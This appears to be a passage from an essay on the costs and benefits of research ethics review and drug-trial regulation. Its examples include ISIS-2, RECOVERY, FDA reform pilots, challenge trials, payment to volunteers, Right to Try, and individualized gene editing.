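4. **Uptake.** Almost no American patients received a clot-dissolving drug before the trial, and 76% of suitable patients did by 1998, a rise of about 75 percentage points.

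Multiplying 19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75 gives about 6,600 American deaths. Whitney and Schneider rounded less and got 6,538. The ethicist Hunter (2015) challenges that figure in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*

Whitney and Schneider use the uptake in 1998 to estimate the effect of a delay in the 1980s. They assume that a late result changes when doctors start to adopt a treatment but not how fast they do it. Doctors then reach every level of use eight months late, so the total number of patients who miss out is the same as if use had been the full 75 points lower for eight months.

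The total changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the calculation | Estimated American deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 6,500 |
| Americans enrol as many patients per head of population as the British (20-month delay) | 16,300 |
| Six-month delay, the cautious estimate of Rory Collins, one of the trial's organisers | 4,900 |
| Benefit of streptokinase without aspirin, about 2.8 deaths per 100 patients | 3,300 |
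| 77-day delay, the average time in ethics review in New South Wales in 2012 | 2,100 |

The fourth row matters because the uptake figure covers only clot-dissolving drugs, while aspirin was cheap and already in every hospital. Whitney and Schneider also assume that American doctors were waiting for ISIS-2. An Italian trial of nearly 12,000 patients had reported in 1986 that streptokinase saves lives, so some doctors might have changed their practice without ISIS-2.

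Whitney and Schneider follow Collins in blaming those eight months on American consent rules, which required people in the middle of a heart attack to sign a 1,750-word form. No ethics board spent that time deliberating. British doctors only had to mention that the patient would be part of some research. Hunter objects that the deaths cannot be blamed on regulation, because researchers ought to obtain proper consent whether or not a regulation requires it. Hunter is partly right, since researchers did owe patients an honest explanation, and few people would now defend the British practice. But they did not owe 1,750 words to somebody with crushing chest pain. A fair count would include only the deaths caused by requiring more than an honest explanation, and nobody can work out that number from the enrolment figures.

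Consent rules can also harm the people in a trial. According to a letter in *The Lancet* reported by Medical Xpress (2011), patients with severe head injuries began treatment more than an hour later where doctors needed a relative's written consent.

Hunter's other main objection is that researchers waiting for approval work on something else, so the total amount of research, and of lives saved, stays about the same. This doesn't follow. A team that finishes one trial a year still does so if every trial starts two months late, but each result also arrives two months late, and patients treated in those two months get the older treatment.

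The method works best for a late trial of a treatment that proved effective and that doctors then adopted. Whitney and Schneider count only trials that found a fall in deaths, which is reasonable for adding up past losses but not for judging a protocol whose result nobody knows yet. By their figures, each month of delay to ISIS-2 led to about 820 additional deaths. For an untested drug with the same potential, the expected loss is about 80 lives a month at the usual one-in-ten chance of approval, and less if a rival drug becomes available first.

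### What the boards prevent

Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that a full analysis would also count the lives that regulation saves, but there is hardly any evidence on this. Hunter, who defends ethics review, says the best evidence is indirect and comes from a study of the letters in which committees explained their decisions. Most of the harms the committees had identified were minor. Greg Koski, who once ran the federal office that oversees research on people, admitted that there was no direct evidence that ethics review prevents harm.

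Whitney later wrote a book on the subject. According to a review of it on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Both numbers are guesses, and deaths prevented are especially hard to estimate because researchers who expect a board to refuse a dangerous study may never propose it.

Boards also disagree widely. Lee Green, a family doctor at the University of Michigan, and colleagues submitted one low-risk observational study to the boards of 43 clinics for American veterans and reported the results in 2006. The study qualified for the quicker procedure, and ten boards used it. Another 31 required a full review, one exempted the study, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Most of the changes boards demanded concerned the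 wording of the consent form.

At least some of those boards must have been wrong, though the strictest board isn't always the wrong one. Hunter gives the example of an international study that ran into trouble with a New Zealand committee. The researchers thought the committee was overzealous, but it may have been the only one that noticed the risks.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, tested boards more directly. It invented a company and a gel for surgeons to leave in patients' abdomens, and sent the protocol to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, and the third approved it unanimously. In 2023 the GAO reported that the FDA was inspecting about 133 of the country's roughly 2,300 boards a year, while the other federal office responsible for them aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. Although the United States had introduced ethics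 review in 1966, the GAO recommended that the government work out how to measure whether boards protect people.

So nobody can show whether ethics review saves more lives than it loses. The case for keeping it rests on what investigators owe to the people they experiment on. That obligation is a good reason to have a competent board check each trial once, but it doesn't justify a median wait of 286 days for a study that carries almost no risk.

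### RECOVERY

In March 2020 Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University enrolled the first patient in RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, nine days after drafting the protocol. By mid-June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for about 60 years, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen. They also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not save lives.

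The trial kept the main protections. The British regulator authorised it, a research ethics committee approved it, and an independent committee watched the results for signs of harm. Patients gave written consent, or a relative did if the patient was too ill. If no relative was available, a doctor not involved in the trial could decide. Computers assigned treatments at random, which let the researchers tell that one drug worked and another didn't.

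The researchers dropped much of the usual trial procedure. They used no placebos and kept the consent documents short. Hospital staff filled in a brief online form when a patient joined and another at the end, and the researchers took much of the remaining information from national health records. More than 170 hospitals relied on one ethics approval.

RECOVERY is poor evidence that first-in-human trials could start in nine days, because doctors already knew the side effects of dexamethasone. It also started quickly partly because officials moved Covid trials to the front of the queue and stopped setting up most other studies. Not every trial can get that priority, but the short forms and single approval would work just as well in an ordinary year.

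### One board for many hospitals

American trials without federal money can still go through dozens of separate reviews. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wants to end this as part of Operation TrialBlazer, a plan it announced on 22 June 2026. The FDA is considering a rule that would make one board responsible for each multi-site trial, as federal rules already require for most government-funded research.

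Replacing separate hospital boards with a single board mostly removes repeated work and loses few useful second opinions. Suppose that each of 30 hospital boards has a 20% chance of spotting a hidden danger in a protocol. If each board acts alone, an average of six will spot it and protect their own patients, while the other 24 hospitals go ahead. If one board decides for all of them, there is a 20% chance that all 30 hospitals are protected. The average number of patients protected is the same, for a thirtieth of the work. Separate boards protect more patients only if the first to notice the danger warns the others, and boards don't publish their decisions. The single board could also use some of the savings to hire a toxicologist.

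The weakness is that sponsors can choose the board. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten describes small clinics switching between commercial boards when one is slow, and says trials take at least twice as long to start at large universities with their own boards. That is an anecdote, but a company that competes for customers on speed has a reason to ask fewer questions, and the GAO's test with an invented gel shows the risk. A single-board rule therefore needs more inspections than the government now carries out.

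The rule would do little for most first-in-human trials, which usually run at one hospital or a few. HHS lists it among the measures for later stages of development.

### What Operation TrialBlazer would shorten

HHS reports that sponsors take 380 days on average from requesting a meeting with the FDA to submitting an IND, the application to start human trials. The FDA then has 30 days to review it, and ethics approval, contracts and other requirements can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols.

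Only part of the 380 days is time spent waiting on the government. The wait for the meeting takes up to 60 days, and sponsors spend much of the rest making the drug and testing it on animals. They would have to do some of that work under any rules. The 13 months is a maximum, so adding it to an average overstates the typical time.

The FDA believes that sponsors could save 6 to 12 months by sending only the data that a phase 1 trial requires. The saving would come from skipping unnecessary work before they apply, such as describing how they would manufacture the drug for sale or identifying every trace impurity, when the trial needs only a small, closely controlled batch. None of it would come from ethics review. HHS gives no calculation for the figure. A saving that large would be between half and nearly all of the 380-day average, so the figure probably describes sponsors who now prepare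 far too much, not typical ones.

HHS also wants boards to review a protocol while the FDA is reviewing it, instead of waiting for the IND to take effect. This should be one of the least burdensome ways to save time, since at worst a board has to review a protocol again after the FDA changes it.

### The Expedited IND Pilot

The FDA (2026) began piloting a different procedure on 15 September. Sponsors now usually get one meeting with the agency before they apply, when the file is nearly complete. In the pilot, a sponsor works from an early stage with a "qualified research institution", which may be a university hospital, a hospital network, a regulatory consultancy or a contract research organisation (a company that runs trials for others). The institution advises on the animal and laboratory data, the trial plan and the manufacturing. The sponsor sends the FDA each part as it is ready, so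 the agency can object to one part, such as the animal studies, before the sponsor has finished the others.

Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, explains that the ethics board should review the protocol while the FDA reviews the final file. Only the FDA can decide whether the trial may go ahead. Applications for the FDA's expedited IND pilot closed on 30 October, and the agency aims to choose the participants by 18 December. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) expects the first INDs in 2027. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that Diamantas, who launched the pilot, has since left, and that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

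The main worry is who would pay the institutions. Chew and Hauke, in *Beyond The IND Clock*, point out that under the proposal sponsors would pay them once the pilot ended, at fees the FDA would not set. One organisation could advise on the application, run the ethics board that approves the trial and host the trial, and it would earn most if the trial went ahead. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, opposed the pilot as proposed, partly for these reasons, in *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026). The industry trade group BIO also had concerns and asked the FDA to keep the institutions separate from ethics-board work, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot*.

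Sponsors already pay consultants for advice. The danger is that others will treat paid advice as an independent review, much as most board chairs in the survey by Baugh and colleagues already read too much into an IND. A respected university's name on the file would make that mistake more likely. The FDA may later judge institutions by whether their clients' applications run into trouble. That would encourage them to find the faults the FDA looks for, but not to tell a sponsor that its drug probably won't work.

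The FDA plans to measure the quality of applications, the number of clinical holds (its orders stopping a trial) and the time to the first trial. In *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026), the MRCT Center, a clinical trials centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, supports the aim but asks for stronger safeguards for the institutions' independence. It also wants the FDA to measure participants' safety as well as speed. Measuring safety is right in principle, but the pilot will include too few trials to do it by counting accidents. Even if 20 trials ran without an accident, the true rate could still be about one in seven. Fewer holds could result from either better applications or more trusting reviewers. The FDA could learn more by rechecking a sample of files, using staff who don't know which ones came through the pilot.

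### Australia and China

HHS presents both countries as faster rivals.

| | United States | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's part before the trial | FDA can object within 30 days | Sponsor notifies the regulator | Review of similar length to the FDA's |
| Time to start | Up to 13 months more for ethics approval, contracts and other steps | Under 70 days from the final protocol | Sponsor must commit to starting within 12 weeks |

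Under Australia's notification system, the regulator does not assess the data in advance for most trials. An ethics committee decides whether the science and the safety evidence are good enough. This avoids the American problem of each reviewer relying on the other. But if the committee misses a danger, no one else is likely to catch it before the first dose, so the committee needs its own experts.

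The Australian approval times of 21 to 28 days deserve caution, because HHS took them from a white paper by a contract research company that sells trial services there. Hunter reports that applications in New South Wales in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in ethics review, and the quickest took 33. Early trials funded by companies may well go to faster committees, which face the same commercial pressure as the American ones.

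China has combined a quick review with a deadline for the sponsor. It also lets hospital researchers start some trials of cell and gene therapies, so a treatment can reach people if a researcher has the interest and the funding. HHS concedes that this involves "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". Jesse Gelsinger's death shows that accepting those tradeoffs in gene therapy is unwise. The deadline is better to copy because it puts pressure on sponsors and hospitals' lawyers without removing any safety check.

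Competition is the declared motive for the American reforms. HHS notes that China overtook the United States in share of phase 1 trials in 2021. Karim Mikhail wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that trials that can take up to two years in America take nine months in China. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), officials have also discussed charging higher fees for applications without American trial data.

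Winning trials back from other countries is a weaker reason for speed than the one Savulescu gives. If a cancer drug passes its first trial sooner in Shanghai than in Boston, patients everywhere may get it sooner. Americans do lose something when a trial is held abroad, because dying patients can't easily join it and the FDA has less say in how it is run. But competing for trials gives a government a reason to match its laxest rival. If its aim is to save patients' lives, it has to ask what each delay achieves.

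### Less work or a lower standard

Asking whether a step could have changed the decision separates the reforms fairly well:

| Reform | What disappears | Effect on participants' protection |
|---|---|---|
| One board per trial | Repeat reviews of one protocol | Little, if the board is competent |
| Ethics and FDA review at the same time | Waiting | None |
| Manufacturing data limited to phase 1 needs | Data about a product for sale | None, if the trial batch is tested |
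| One animal species where sponsors now use two | A second chance to see harm | Lower, unless the second species adds nothing |
| No advance review by the regulator | An independent check | Lower, unless the ethics board takes over the work |

Relaxing animal tests can thus belong in either group, depending on the drug. HHS's plans to change the Common Rule, the shared federal rule for research that government departments conduct or fund, can also belong in either. The plans concern which studies are exempt from ordinary board review and what counts as undue influence on participants.

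There is a good case for wider exemptions. In 2007 a federal office stopped a project in which Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University had intensive care staff follow a short checklist, including washing their hands, when inserting a tube into a vein. The university's board had treated the project as exempt. Infections had fallen sharply, and Whitney cites the case as one where oversight put patients' lives at risk. Australia, Britain and the Netherlands also exempt some low-risk studies, according to *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews*. An exemption for checklists removes no protection that patients need, since any good hospital would give them the same care, but one broad enough to cover an extra biopsy would. Neither exemption would get new drugs tested in people sooner, because the FDA's own rules require board review of drug trials.

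Undue influence is an offer so attractive that it leads people to take a risk they would otherwise refuse. Ethics boards cite it when they limit what sponsors may pay volunteers. A narrower definition could allow higher payments and speed up recruitment for phase 1 trials, but volunteers would still face the same risks. The change would therefore be an improvement only if they can judge those risks as well when offered a large payment as when offered a small one.

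## When patients or volunteers choose the risk

Some of the people whom a slow, careful trial protects don't want the protection. A dying patient may prefer an untested drug to a long wait, and a healthy person may be willing to fall ill so that a vaccine arrives sooner. If they understand the danger and accept it, a regulator or an ethics board needs some other reason to refuse them. The argument for letting them go ahead has three premises and a conclusion:

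1. A competent adult may take serious risks with their own body, for their own sake or for someone else's.
2. This person understands the risk, as far as anyone does, and accepts it freely.
3. The risk falls on nobody else.
4. So protecting this person is not a good enough reason to stop or delay the treatment.

Most people already accept the first premise, since they let others fight fires and donate a kidney. The conclusion only lets patients risk their own safety. It doesn't oblige a company to supply the drug or a doctor to inject it. It also doesn't cover precautions that exist for other people's benefit, such as a comparison group, which future patients need to find out whether the drug works.

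The second premise is false for babies, and for anyone who misunderstands the trial or is pushed into it by illness or money. Nobody can understand a risk that researchers haven't discovered, but a volunteer can accept an unknown risk if the researchers admit that it is unknown and disclose what they do know. The researchers in Jesse Gelsinger's trial did not disclose everything they knew.

### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

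In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (March 2020), Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing the usual phase 3 trials of Covid-19 vaccines with challenge trials. In an ordinary phase 3 trial of a vaccine, thousands of people receive the vaccine or a placebo and go about their lives, and researchers wait for enough of them to catch the disease.

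Under the proposal, researchers would first give unvaccinated volunteers increasing doses of the virus, to find one that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. About 100 new volunteers would then receive a vaccine or a placebo, followed by the virus. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including elderly people, would take it in an ordinary study of short-term side effects.

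Volunteers would gain little, so the case depends on their consent and on the value of speed. Eyal and colleagues compare them to volunteer firefighters and organ donors. They would accept only healthy people aged 20 to 45, test how well each person understood the risks, and keep everyone in isolation until they could no longer infect others. They exclude children, even though children seldom get severe Covid-19, because an adult's consent is more reliable.

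Early estimates put the chance of dying from an infection at about 0.03% for people in their twenties and 0.16% for people in their forties. If all 100 volunteers caught the disease, the chance of at least one death would therefore be between 3% and 15%, depending on their ages, and lower if they were healthier than average. By comparison, Eyal and colleagues thought that an earlier vaccine could save thousands of lives, or conceivably millions.

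They also argue that the volunteers' net risk might be close to zero, or even negative, because many of them would have caught the virus anyway and had worse care. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the sooner the trial produced a vaccine, the more likely a volunteer would have been to escape infection until then without joining the trial. Choosing people from places with high infection rates lowers the calculated added risk, but some of those people are in danger only because they have crowded homes or can't work remotely.

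Critics had other objections. Doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19 in March 2020. They could reliably cure cholera, for which the FDA had approved a vaccine in 2016 based largely on a challenge trial. Researchers could not have warned volunteers about long Covid, which was still unknown. Infected volunteers who wanted to withdraw would have had to stay in isolation. A vaccine that protects people of 25 may also not protect people of 80. Eyal and colleagues would have compared the immune responses of the two age groups, which is reasonable but depends on knowing which responses protect against the disease.

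None of these objections shows that an informed 25-year-old should not have been allowed to volunteer. The most important objection turned out to be about time. Quartz's *Will challenge trials give us a coronavirus vaccine faster* reported an estimate that challenge trials would be at least four months quicker than standard ones, but noted that scientists would first have to grow the virus, test it in animals, get it certified for human use and find the right dose. Dozens of academics signed a letter, publicised by Rep. Seth Moulton's office, urging the US National Institutes of Health to start these preparations immediately.

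Britain approved the first Covid-19 challenge study in February 2021, more than ten months after the proposal, and researchers from Imperial College London infected the first volunteers in March. By then the British regulator had authorised the Pfizer vaccine, on 2 December 2020, and the AstraZeneca vaccine, on 30 December. The study aimed to find a suitable dose of the virus, not to test a vaccine, and its 36 volunteers, aged 18 to 29, all received the same very small dose. Two turned out to have had an earlier infection, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. Sixteen had mild to moderate symptoms and none became seriously ill, but 15 had a reduced or distorted sense of smell, and a few of them had not fully recovered their sense of smell after three months.

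A faster start might not have helped much either. Pfizer began its large trial in late July 2020 and had a clear result by 9 November. The FDA wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their second dose, and the doses were three weeks apart, so the safety data alone took almost three months. The 3,000-person study in the proposal would have taken about as long, and would have started only after the challenge trial succeeded.

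The ordinary trials were quick because so many people were catching the virus that autumn. Eyal had worried that infections would fall too low for a trial to finish, as had happened with Ebola vaccines in Liberia and Sierra Leone. That was a sensible fear in the spring of 2020, and a good reason to prepare a challenge trial as a backup. But volunteers who agree to be infected can speed up only the stage of testing that a challenge trial replaces, and the ordinary trials it would have replaced turned out to be fast.

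### Paying people to take part

The British volunteers received about £4,500 each for some 17 days in quarantine and a year of follow-up. That is about £11 for each hour in quarantine, a little above the minimum wage at the time, so the payment covered their time and included almost nothing for the risk.

American figures are similar. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, one study found a median payment of $3,070 per phase 1 trial with healthy volunteers, and a government analysis of 7,648 American studies found that about 60% offered some payment.

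Supporters of paying volunteers argue that everyone else involved in a trial earns money from it, while volunteers give up time, comfort and some safety for a result that a company will sell. Refusing to pay them doesn't make the drug any safer, and it restricts volunteering to people who can afford two weeks without wages.

The usual worry about payment is undue influence, which ethicists often call undue inducement. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks this worry is mostly confused. He argues that if an ethics board has already found a trial's risks reasonable, a person who joins for the money is not making a seriously bad choice. His argument depends on the board judging risks well, and many board chairs are not fully confident about judging early trials. It also depends on the trial being equally reasonable for everybody who joins, which isn't true of a volunteer who hides a heart condition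 to qualify.

Concealment by volunteers seems to be a larger problem than misjudgement of risk. In a study published in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues tested payment in two real trials, offering people either nothing or one of two sums, up to $500, to join. Enrolment rose from 22% without payment to 47% at the highest sum in one trial, and hardly changed in the other. Payment did not make people less sensitive to risk in either trial. But both trials were fairly safe, and few people would lie for $500. In a 2013 survey of 100 Americans who had joined several studies, three-quarters admitted to having hidden some health information from researchers. Hiding it endangers the volunteers and may distort results that patients later rely on.

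The timing of payment can matter as much as the amount. If a sponsor pays volunteers only when they finish a study, those who feel ill have a reason not to report it. The FDA therefore advises that payment build up as the study goes on. Compensation for injury is a fairer response to risk than a larger fee, because it goes to the few people who are harmed. British industry guidelines commit companies to pay injured volunteers without proof of fault, whereas American rules require only that the consent form for a riskier study explain whether any compensation is available.

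In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department, HHS, asked for comments on paying people who take part in trials. The request concerns fraud law more than ethics, because a company that pays a patient on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, may break a law against buying business that the government pays for. The inspector general has approved some arrangements for waiving patients' share of their medical bills, but has given little guidance on transport, childcare or stipends. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA moves to accelerate US clinical development* (2026), the inspector general asked which payments help people take part, what caps to set, who may pay, and whether review by an ethics board is a meaningful safeguard. Comments were due by 24 August, and the request changes no law.

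A clear rule allowing sponsors to cover travel, childcare and medical bills would be an easy improvement, because those payments cover expenses without rewarding anyone for taking a risk. Bonuses for enrolling or finishing, which are also in the request, are harder to defend. HHS is separately planning to redefine undue influence, and together the two changes could allow much larger payments to both patients and healthy volunteers.

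### Patients with no other option

Seriously ill patients have two legal ways to get an unapproved drug outside a trial in the United States. Under expanded access, often called compassionate use, the FDA lets a doctor treat a patient who has no satisfactory alternative. Under the Right to Try Act, which President Trump signed in May 2018, the doctor and the company can provide the drug without asking the FDA.

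| | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Serious or life-threatening | Life-threatening |
| Other options | No satisfactory treatment, and no way to join a trial | Approved treatments tried, and no way to join a trial of the drug |
| Earlier testing | No fixed minimum; the FDA judges the evidence | Phase 1 complete, development still active |
| FDA permission | Required | Not required |
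| Ethics board | Required; one member can agree for a single patient | Not required |
| Company's agreement | Required | Required |
| Patient's consent | Required | Required, in writing |

In an emergency, the FDA can grant expanded access by telephone within hours, and the doctor informs the ethics board within five working days. The agency receives well over a thousand requests a year and allows more than 99% of them. Patients use Right to Try far less, and companies have reported its use for only a few drugs a year.

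The law removed a step that almost never stopped anybody. The usual obstacle is the company, and neither route requires it to supply a drug. It may have made only enough for its trials, or may fear that a death in a very sick patient will damage its application. Right to Try reduces that fear by restricting how the FDA can use bad outcomes when judging the drug. It is strange to restrict this evidence on a patient's behalf, because it would help protect other patients.

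Patients who use Right to Try also lose the FDA's advice. In about one expanded access request in ten, FDA reviewers suggested changes such as a different dose or extra monitoring, sometimes based on confidential data that the patient's doctor couldn't see. Right to Try patients consent without that knowledge. Most drugs that pass phase 1 still fail later, and a small trial that found a tolerable dose gives little evidence about whether the drug works. Right to Try therefore makes the second premise less likely to be true, while saving a few hours or days.

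The argument from consent is still a good one for these patients. In Savulescu's example, Bill is lost in the desert with no water and should be free to try the helicopter. But the argument doesn't favor Right to Try over expanded access, which also lets patients try an unapproved treatment and has someone review its safety first.

Some states have gone further than the federal Right to Try law. In 2022 Arizona extended its own right-to-try law to treatments made for a single patient from their genetic information, and Georgia and several other states have followed. These treatments can't complete an ordinary phase 1 trial because only one person will take them. In 2023 Montana allowed patients who are not terminally ill to receive experimental drugs that have passed phase 1, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that provide them. It is unclear how much these laws can achieve, because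 federal law still restricts the distribution of unapproved drugs. A bill first introduced in Congress in 2022 would confirm that the federal Right to Try law covers otherwise illegal drugs such as psilocybin and MDMA.

A few hundred patients taking a drug outside its trials do little harm to research, but tens of thousands can do a great deal. In 2020 more than 90,000 Americans in hospital with Covid-19 received convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who have recovered, through a single expanded access programme. The programme had no comparison group, so researchers could only compare patients who got plasma early with those who got it late, or patients whose plasma had more antibodies with those whose plasma had fewer. The British RECOVERY trial assigned 11,558 patients at random to plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died within 28 days.

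If one in eight of the American patients had joined a randomised comparison, it would have been about as large as the British one and could have produced an answer within months. Each patient and doctor made a reasonable choice, but the government went wrong by organising a huge supply of an unproven treatment without using any of it to find out whether it worked. Individual consent could not make up for that, because other patients needed the answer.

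### KJ Muldoon

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe form of CPS1 deficiency. Like Jesse Gelsinger's disease, it is a urea cycle disorder, which lets ammonia from digested protein build up in the blood. KJ made essentially none of the enzyme he needed. Half of babies with the disease die in their first week, according to the patients' foundation NUCDF in *Rare Disease Day at NIH offers update on KJ Muldoon* (2026). A liver transplant can treat it, but a baby usually has to be about six months old, and any surge of ammonia before then can damage the brain or kill.

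Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, a doctor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania had been working on gene editors for the liver. Their treatment, a base editor, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Tiny fat droplets carry it to the liver, where a short guide molecule directs it to the mutation. The researchers can target a different mutation by replacing the guide. An earlier version for a different disease had taken them 18 months to develop, while KJ's took six.

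| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | A doctor tests KJ's ammonia about a day after birth; genetic tests soon identify his mutation |
| Next six months | The team designs the editor, tests it in cells, mice and monkeys, and manufactures it |
| February 2025 | The FDA allows the treatment one week after the application |
| 25 February 2025 | First infusion, at a low dose |
| March and April 2025 | Two further infusions, at a higher dose |
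| June 2025 | KJ goes home |

The application was for single-patient expanded access. The FDA's speed saved about three weeks of its usual 30 days, whereas cutting the development time from 18 months to six saved a year.

The laboratory evidence was unusually relevant because the researchers bred mice that carried KJ's own mutation. The editor corrected it in up to 42% of the DNA in their livers. Results in mice often don't carry over to people because mouse and human biology differ, but these mice had the piece of human DNA that the drug targets. Tests in mice can't show whether the editor will also change the wrong place in a human genome, so the team looked for such errors in human cells. The team also ran a short safety study in monkeys.

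KJ could not choose the risk himself, so the argument from consent doesn't apply to him. His parents gave permission, but parents may not accept a large risk for a child merely to advance science. The treatment had to be a reasonable risk for KJ's own sake, and it was, because he had a real chance of benefit and every month of waiting for a liver transplant put his brain at risk.

Parents in this position are under extreme pressure, and the doctors asking them had invented the treatment. Ahrens-Nicklas and Musunuru consulted ethics colleagues before approaching the family. The Muldoons wrote a list of questions and met the specialists treating their son. Ahrens-Nicklas said the consent conversations lasted four months. KJ also stayed on the transplant list, so he could still receive the standard treatment. That probably protected him more than any consent form, because his parents were free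 to change their minds.

A year after the first infusion, KJ was walking and talking. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reports that he has had no serious side effects, can eat more protein, needs less medication and controls his ammonia better when he has a cold. Ahrens-Nicklas says the treatment is not a cure. Penn Medicine's *World's first patient treated with personalized CRISPR gene editing therapy* (2025) reports that he now has a much milder form of the disease and that doctors will monitor him for life.

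Nobody knows exactly how many of his liver cells the editor corrected, because a biopsy would have been too dangerous. There is also no comparison group with only one patient. But a child who makes almost none of an enzyme is very unlikely to start tolerating protein by chance, so the evidence of benefit is better than a single case usually provides. The case provides much less evidence about rare or late harms.

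### Terry Horgan

Terry Horgan had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys the muscles and usually kills in early adulthood. His brother Rich founded a charity, Cure Rare Disease, to develop a treatment for him. The treatment used a form of the CRISPR gene-editing system modified to switch on a gene without cutting DNA. The gene makes a version of the muscle protein Terry lacked. In August 2022 the FDA allowed a trial with Terry as its only participant. He received the treatment that October, aged 27. Within a week his heart and lungs failed, and he died eight days after the infusion.

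Angela Lek and colleagues published the case in 2023 and concluded that his immune system had reacted to the virus that carried the treatment. He had received about 100 trillion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, because a treatment for muscle has to reach a large part of the body. He died too early for anyone to learn whether the CRISPR part would have worked.

Horgan, unlike KJ, was an adult who could decide for himself, and he had more reason than most people to accept a large risk. His consent made the trial permissible but no less dangerous. The danger was partly visible in the record of similar treatments. Four boys had died in 2020 and 2021 after high doses of a related virus for another muscle disease, and a young man with Duchenne had died in a Pfizer trial in December 2021. Anyone deciding whether to take such a dose needed to know about those deaths, just as Gelsinger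 needed to know about the monkeys.

The two treatments also differed in dosing, which mattered more than who signed the form. KJ's doctors could start with a low dose, watch him for three weeks and then give more, because the fat droplets can be used repeatedly. A patient who has received a virus usually develops antibodies that block a second dose, so Horgan's doctors had to give the full amount at once. A trial with one participant also has no earlier volunteer whose reaction could serve as a warning. For treatments like Horgan's, only patients in other companies' trials can provide that warning, so those companies need to report their accidents quickly and in detail.

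### The plausible mechanism pathway

KJ's case left the FDA with a problem. Each child with a rare mutation may need a different editor, and nobody can run a randomised trial with one patient. In November 2025 two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, proposed a solution in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which they called the plausible mechanism pathway. They set out five conditions:

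1. Doctors know the specific biological abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or something close to it.
3. Researchers know how the disease develops in untreated patients.
4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached its target.
5. Patients improve.

The FDA followed this with draft guidance in February 2026. The guidance changes the kind of evidence that can meet the existing legal standards. Sponsors must still meet those standards, and there is no new approval pathway, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia describes a single trial covering seven urea cycle disorders, in which good results in as few as five to ten patients might be enough to approve the whole group of gene editors.

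Whether five patients are enough depends almost entirely on the third condition. If one in ten untreated babies would do as well as the treated ones, the chance that five in a row would do so without treatment is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If half would, the chance is 1 in 32 (0.5⁵), and a sponsor that could choose which patients to enrol might easily get that result with a useless drug. A severe urea cycle disorder is much closer to the first case, and most common diseases are closer to the second.

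This is why Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who support the framework for very rare diseases, worry that it will spread to common ones. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they point out that the draft is limited to exceptional cases, while the journal article suggested that the pathway would also be open to common diseases. A senior FDA official, Tracy Beth Høeg, has since said that the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare diseases. Their worry is justified, because many drugs with a convincing mechanism have failed, including most of those that lower amyloid in Alzheimer's disease, and a proper trial is possible for a common disease.

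Trials with few patients give weaker evidence about safety. If none of ten patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be about one in four. Parents of a baby who will probably die might reasonably accept that, but a patient with a manageable illness should not.

On 27 October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, on what happens after the first approval. *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, by the Michigan industry association MichBio, explains that a company could define in advance which parts of its editor may vary, such as the guide molecule. A new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change, and the company could often add it without another trial, using laboratory tests and existing clinical results. It would still have to check each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits. Comments closed on 27 November, according to the FDA's *Individualized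 Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), and the draft is not binding.

This could greatly help families who would otherwise wait for a trial that nobody will ever pay for. But a child who needs a new version will be the first person to take it, and will take it as a licensed medicine. Presumably, no ethics board would review the case beforehand, and the parents would have no research consent form to read. Protection would come from laboratory checks and from follow-up after treatment, and companies using accelerated approval have often been slow to finish follow-up. The FDA could require companies to tell parents on the label when nobody has taken their child's version before, and to publish the outcome for every child treated.
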